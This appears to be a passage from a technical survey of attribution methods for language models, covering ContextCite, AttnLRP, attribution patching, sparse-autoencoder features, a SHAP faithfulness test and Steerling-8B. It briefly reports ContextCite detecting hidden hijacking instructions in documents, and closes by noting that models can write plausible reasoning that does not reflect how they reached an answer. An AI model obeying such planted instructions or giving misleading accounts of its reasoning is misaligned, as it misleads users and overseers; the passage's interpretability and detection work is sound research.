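Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three data sets for summarising news and answering questions. They measured how much the statement's log-probability fell after they deleted the top one, three or five sentences, and how well the scores predicted the effects of random deletions. With 32 copies, ContextCite matched or beat single deletions, gradients, attention weights and semantic similarity. Attention weights did almost as well on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini.

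These are good results for what ContextCite is designed to measure, but the test with random deletions favours it because the method fits its scores to the same kind of deletions. Two applications are less open to this objection. Llama-3-8B was better at judging whether its own answers were correct when it saw only the top-scoring sentences than when it saw the whole context. And when a document contained a hidden instruction meant to hijack the reply, ContextCite gave that instruction the highest score more than 95 per cent of the time, though a person still has to read the flagged sentence and recognise the attack.

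### Relevance propagation through attention

Even 32 runs of a very large model take a lot of compute. AttnLRP needs only about as much as one backward pass. It adapts layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to the *transformer*, the design behind most current language models. A transformer combines information from different tokens through attention. For each token, it computes match scores with other tokens, turns these into weights with a softmax, multiplies each token's values by its weight, and adds the results. The standard LRP rules don't cover the softmax or the multiplication of two varying quantities.

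Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derive rules for both. If xᵢ is an input of the softmax, sᵢ is the matching output and Rᵢ is the relevance that arrives at that output, then xᵢ receives

xᵢ × (Rᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ).

A constant term absorbs the remaining relevance. For the inputs (1, 0), the softmax gives weights of about (0.73, 0.27). If the softmax outputs have relevance (0.6, 0.4), the inputs receive (−0.13, 0). Adding 1 to both inputs leaves the weights unchanged but changes the inputs' relevance to (−0.26, 0.13). Two networks that differ only by such a shift produce the same output, so the rule can violate implementation invariance.

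Achtibat and colleagues found their method more faithful than the alternatives, including perturbation-based methods, in tests on Llama 2, Mixtral, Flan-T5 and vision transformers. The method also scores every hidden unit as it computes attributions, and users of its library, LXT, can use these scores to find important neurons. In one demonstration, a model completed a sentence about where ice bears live with "Arctic". When the researchers disabled the neuron behind that answer and activated others, the answer changed to "Desert" or "Candy Store".

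LRP relevance scores are worth checking against actual deletions, because *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) reports that they can differ from the effects of deleting one token at a time. The name "LRP" is also ambiguous, because early implementations applied LRP rules only in the attention blocks and left out the blocks between them, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025).

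### Inseq and Interpreto

Inseq is a 2023 library for explaining generated text. Miglani and colleagues describe it as building on Captum's methods and focusing on gradient-based scores for single tokens.

*Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor et al., 2025) is a newer library that covers both classifiers and text generators. It has four perturbation-based and six gradient-based methods, as well as deletion and insertion tests. It can score tokens, words or sentences, and by default it explains logits and reports scores for whole words. Earlier words of the reply can receive scores too. In one example, the strongest influence on the reply word "models" is the word "language" just before it.

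Poché and colleagues compare Interpreto with other libraries and mark Captum as not offering a choice between tokens, words and sentences. This seems too strict, since a Captum user can define any of these as a feature, though with more work.

| Tool | What gets a score | Typical cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captum | Parts of the prompt, image segments | For ablation, one run per feature | Worked examples without faithfulness tests |
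| ContextCite | Sentences in the supplied documents | 32 to 256 runs | Deletion tests on two models and three data sets |
| AttnLRP | Tokens and hidden units | About one backward pass | Its developers' faithfulness tests on several models |
| Inseq | Tokens | Depends on the method | Relies on Captum's methods |
| Interpreto | Tokens, words or sentences | 10 to 100 forward passes or 5 to 20 gradients | Code checks on hand-built models |

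### Attribution to units inside the model

Researchers also want to know which internal units produce an answer. They can test this directly with an intervention called *activation patching*. They run the model on two prompts, such as one about Paris and one about Rome, copy a unit's value from the second run into the first, and measure how the output changes. This requires a new run for every unit.

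*Attribution patching* estimates all these changes from two forward passes and one backward pass. If a unit has the value a in the first run and a′ in the second, its score is

(a′ − a) × ∂F/∂a.

Attribution patching estimates the effect of replacing an activation a with its value a′ from a second run as (a′ − a) times the gradient at a. This is input × gradient with the second run as the reference, so it has the same weakness, which is that it ignores changes in the gradient between a and a′. Suppose the output is ReLU(a − 1). If a = 3 and a′ = 0, patching lowers the output from 2 to 0, a change of −2, but the estimate is −3 × 1 = −3. If a = 0.5 and a′ = 3, patching raises the output by 2, but the estimate is 0 because the ReLU is inactive at a = 0.5.

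A variant based on Integrated Gradients averages the slope over points between the two runs. In the first example, the slope is 1 for two-thirds of the way, so the score is −3 × ⅔ = −2, which is correct. The scores can still differ from the effects of patching each unit alone if the program moves many units together to save computation.

Single units often respond to several unrelated things, which makes their scores hard to interpret. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that reconstructs a layer's activations as a combination of many learned patterns, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. People try to name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

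Anthropic's 2025 circuit-tracing work uses related features to draw *attribution graphs*. The researchers replace parts of the model with sparse features and hold the attention weights fixed for one prompt. This makes the effect of one feature on another linear, so each arrow can show the source feature's activation multiplied by a fixed weight. Extra nodes represent what the features fail to reconstruct. Because the graph describes the replacement and not the original model, the researchers check it by changing features in the original model and comparing the results.

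### A test of SHAP on sparse-autoencoder features

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether attribution scores for sparse autoencoder features predict the effects of interventions. They used an autoencoder with 32,768 features for one layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. They trained two small classifiers, or *probes*, one linear and one with a layer of ReLUs, to distinguish positive from negative film reviews using these features.

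The main comparison covered 116 features that were active often enough and had a nonzero weight in the linear probe. Xie and Al-Moubayed raised each feature's activation and measured how GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed. The table gives the rank correlation between the attribution scores and these changes, ignoring signs for "importance" and including them for "direction".

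| Probe | Scores | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP, Integrated Gradients, input × gradient (identical here) | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Linear | Weights of the probe | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| With ReLUs | SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| With ReLUs | Integrated Gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| With ReLUs | Input × gradient | 0.197 | −0.031 |

SHAP scores therefore predicted the size of an effect weakly to moderately and barely predicted its direction. With the second probe, the three attribution methods agreed much more with one another (0.42 to 0.80) than with the interventions, so their agreement was not evidence of faithfulness.

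The result for direction is weaker evidence about SHAP than it seems, because the scores in the table are averages over many reviews. For the linear probe, a feature's averaged score is its weight multiplied by the difference between its mean activation in 2,000 test reviews and its mean activation in 100 background reviews. Both sets are random samples from the same collection, so the difference is mostly noise and its sign is nearly random. The weights, whose signs aren't affected by this noise, predicted direction much better. In a separate test on single sentences, limited to active features, individual SHAP scores also predicted direction better than the averaged scores, though still weakly (0.144 for the linear probe).

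The scores and interventions also concern different outputs, since the scores explain the probe's output and the interventions measure effects on GPT-2's. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this mismatch deliberately, because people want explanations of the language model. But a low correlation may mean that the probe and GPT-2 use the features differently, even if SHAP describes the probe perfectly.

They also edited sentences so that they knew which features had changed. When they added a clause with a clear opinion, SHAP separated the changed features from others fairly well, scoring 0.792, where chance gives 0.5. When they deleted a sentence's opinion word, the score was 0.520. They suspect that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. The baseline may also be a reason. Most of these features are usually inactive, so a feature that a deletion switches off ends up near its average value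 and gets almost no credit, like a black pixel with a black baseline.

The experiment covers one small model, one layer and one task, and several of its correlations disappeared under stricter statistical correction.

### Training a model so that masking is a valid test

Deleting or replacing words can create off-distribution inputs. Researchers usually look for a better replacement, but Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) change the model's training in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Their company, Guide Labs, built Steerling-8B, a *diffusion language model* that learns to restore random tokens hidden behind a special mask token. The share of hidden tokens varies from none to all during training, so masking a token to measure its effect gives the model a kind of input that was common in training.

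Madsen and colleagues argue that methods applied after ordinary training cannot guarantee faithful scores. Their reasons are that gradients measure only the effects of tiny changes, removal tests use inputs outside the training distribution, and two equally accurate models can give contradictory explanations. In their view, a faithful attribution has to predict the effects of interventions of a kind that training prepared the model for.

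Steerling-8B also computes part of each output from about 33,000 named concepts, so every logit is an exact sum of contributions from named concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder. After training on about 1.35 trillion tokens, its average benchmark score was within roughly 10 per cent of those of similarly sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. In smaller models trained with different amounts of computation, the added constraints reduced performance by about the same amount throughout, and the measures of interpretability improved as computation increased.

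This is encouraging evidence that such a design need not ruin a model. It is weaker evidence for the token scores, because all four interpretability measures concern the concepts, and none compares a token's score with the effect of masking that token.

The token scores come from Integrated Gradients, with the mask token's embedding as the baseline. The model was trained on only the two ends of the path from the mask to the real token, never on a mixture, although Madsen and colleagues describe the whole path as made of states it was trained on. Simply masking the token and running the model again would fit their definition better. The baseline has some independent support, since the mask embedding was generally the best baseline for Integrated Gradients in the planted-word tests on BERT, which also learned by restoring masked words.

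### Models that reason before they answer

Many recent models write long reasoning before the final answer, so the prompt can affect the answer directly or through that reasoning, and attribution has to account for both. Suppose a user tells a model that the price of a pen is 4 dollars and asks for the price of 30 pens. The model writes "4 × 30 = 120" and answers 120. If a program changes the 4 in the prompt to 5 but keeps the written reasoning, the model will probably still answer 120, and the price gets an attribution score near zero. If the model reasons again from the new prompt, it will probably answer 150, and the price gets a high score.

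Both scores are correct. The first measures the direct effect of the prompt on the answer, and the second also includes the prompt's effect through the reasoning. Captum and ContextCite score a later part of a reply with the earlier part fixed, so applying them only to the final answer measures the direct effect. A user who wants to know which part of a prompt led to an answer will usually need the second score.

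That score takes far more computation. With 32 altered prompts, 10 attempts at each and 5,000 tokens of reasoning per attempt, the model must generate 1.6 million tokens to explain one answer. The score would still be imprecise, because an answer's probability estimated from 10 attempts has a standard error of up to 0.16. The experiments on ContextCite, AttnLRP and SHAP described above don't measure this effect, so their results may not apply to models that reason at length.

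Madsen and colleagues, citing studies from 2023 to 2025, warn that a model can write a plausible chain of reasoning that doesn't reflect how it reached the answer. Reading the reasoning is therefore not a safe substitute for attribution, but attribution can help test the reasoning if a researcher treats each step as a feature. The researcher changes one step, keeps the others and checks whether the answer changes, which would show that the model used that step. If the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the step or recovered the same information from the rest of the text, so the researcher should also change related steps together.
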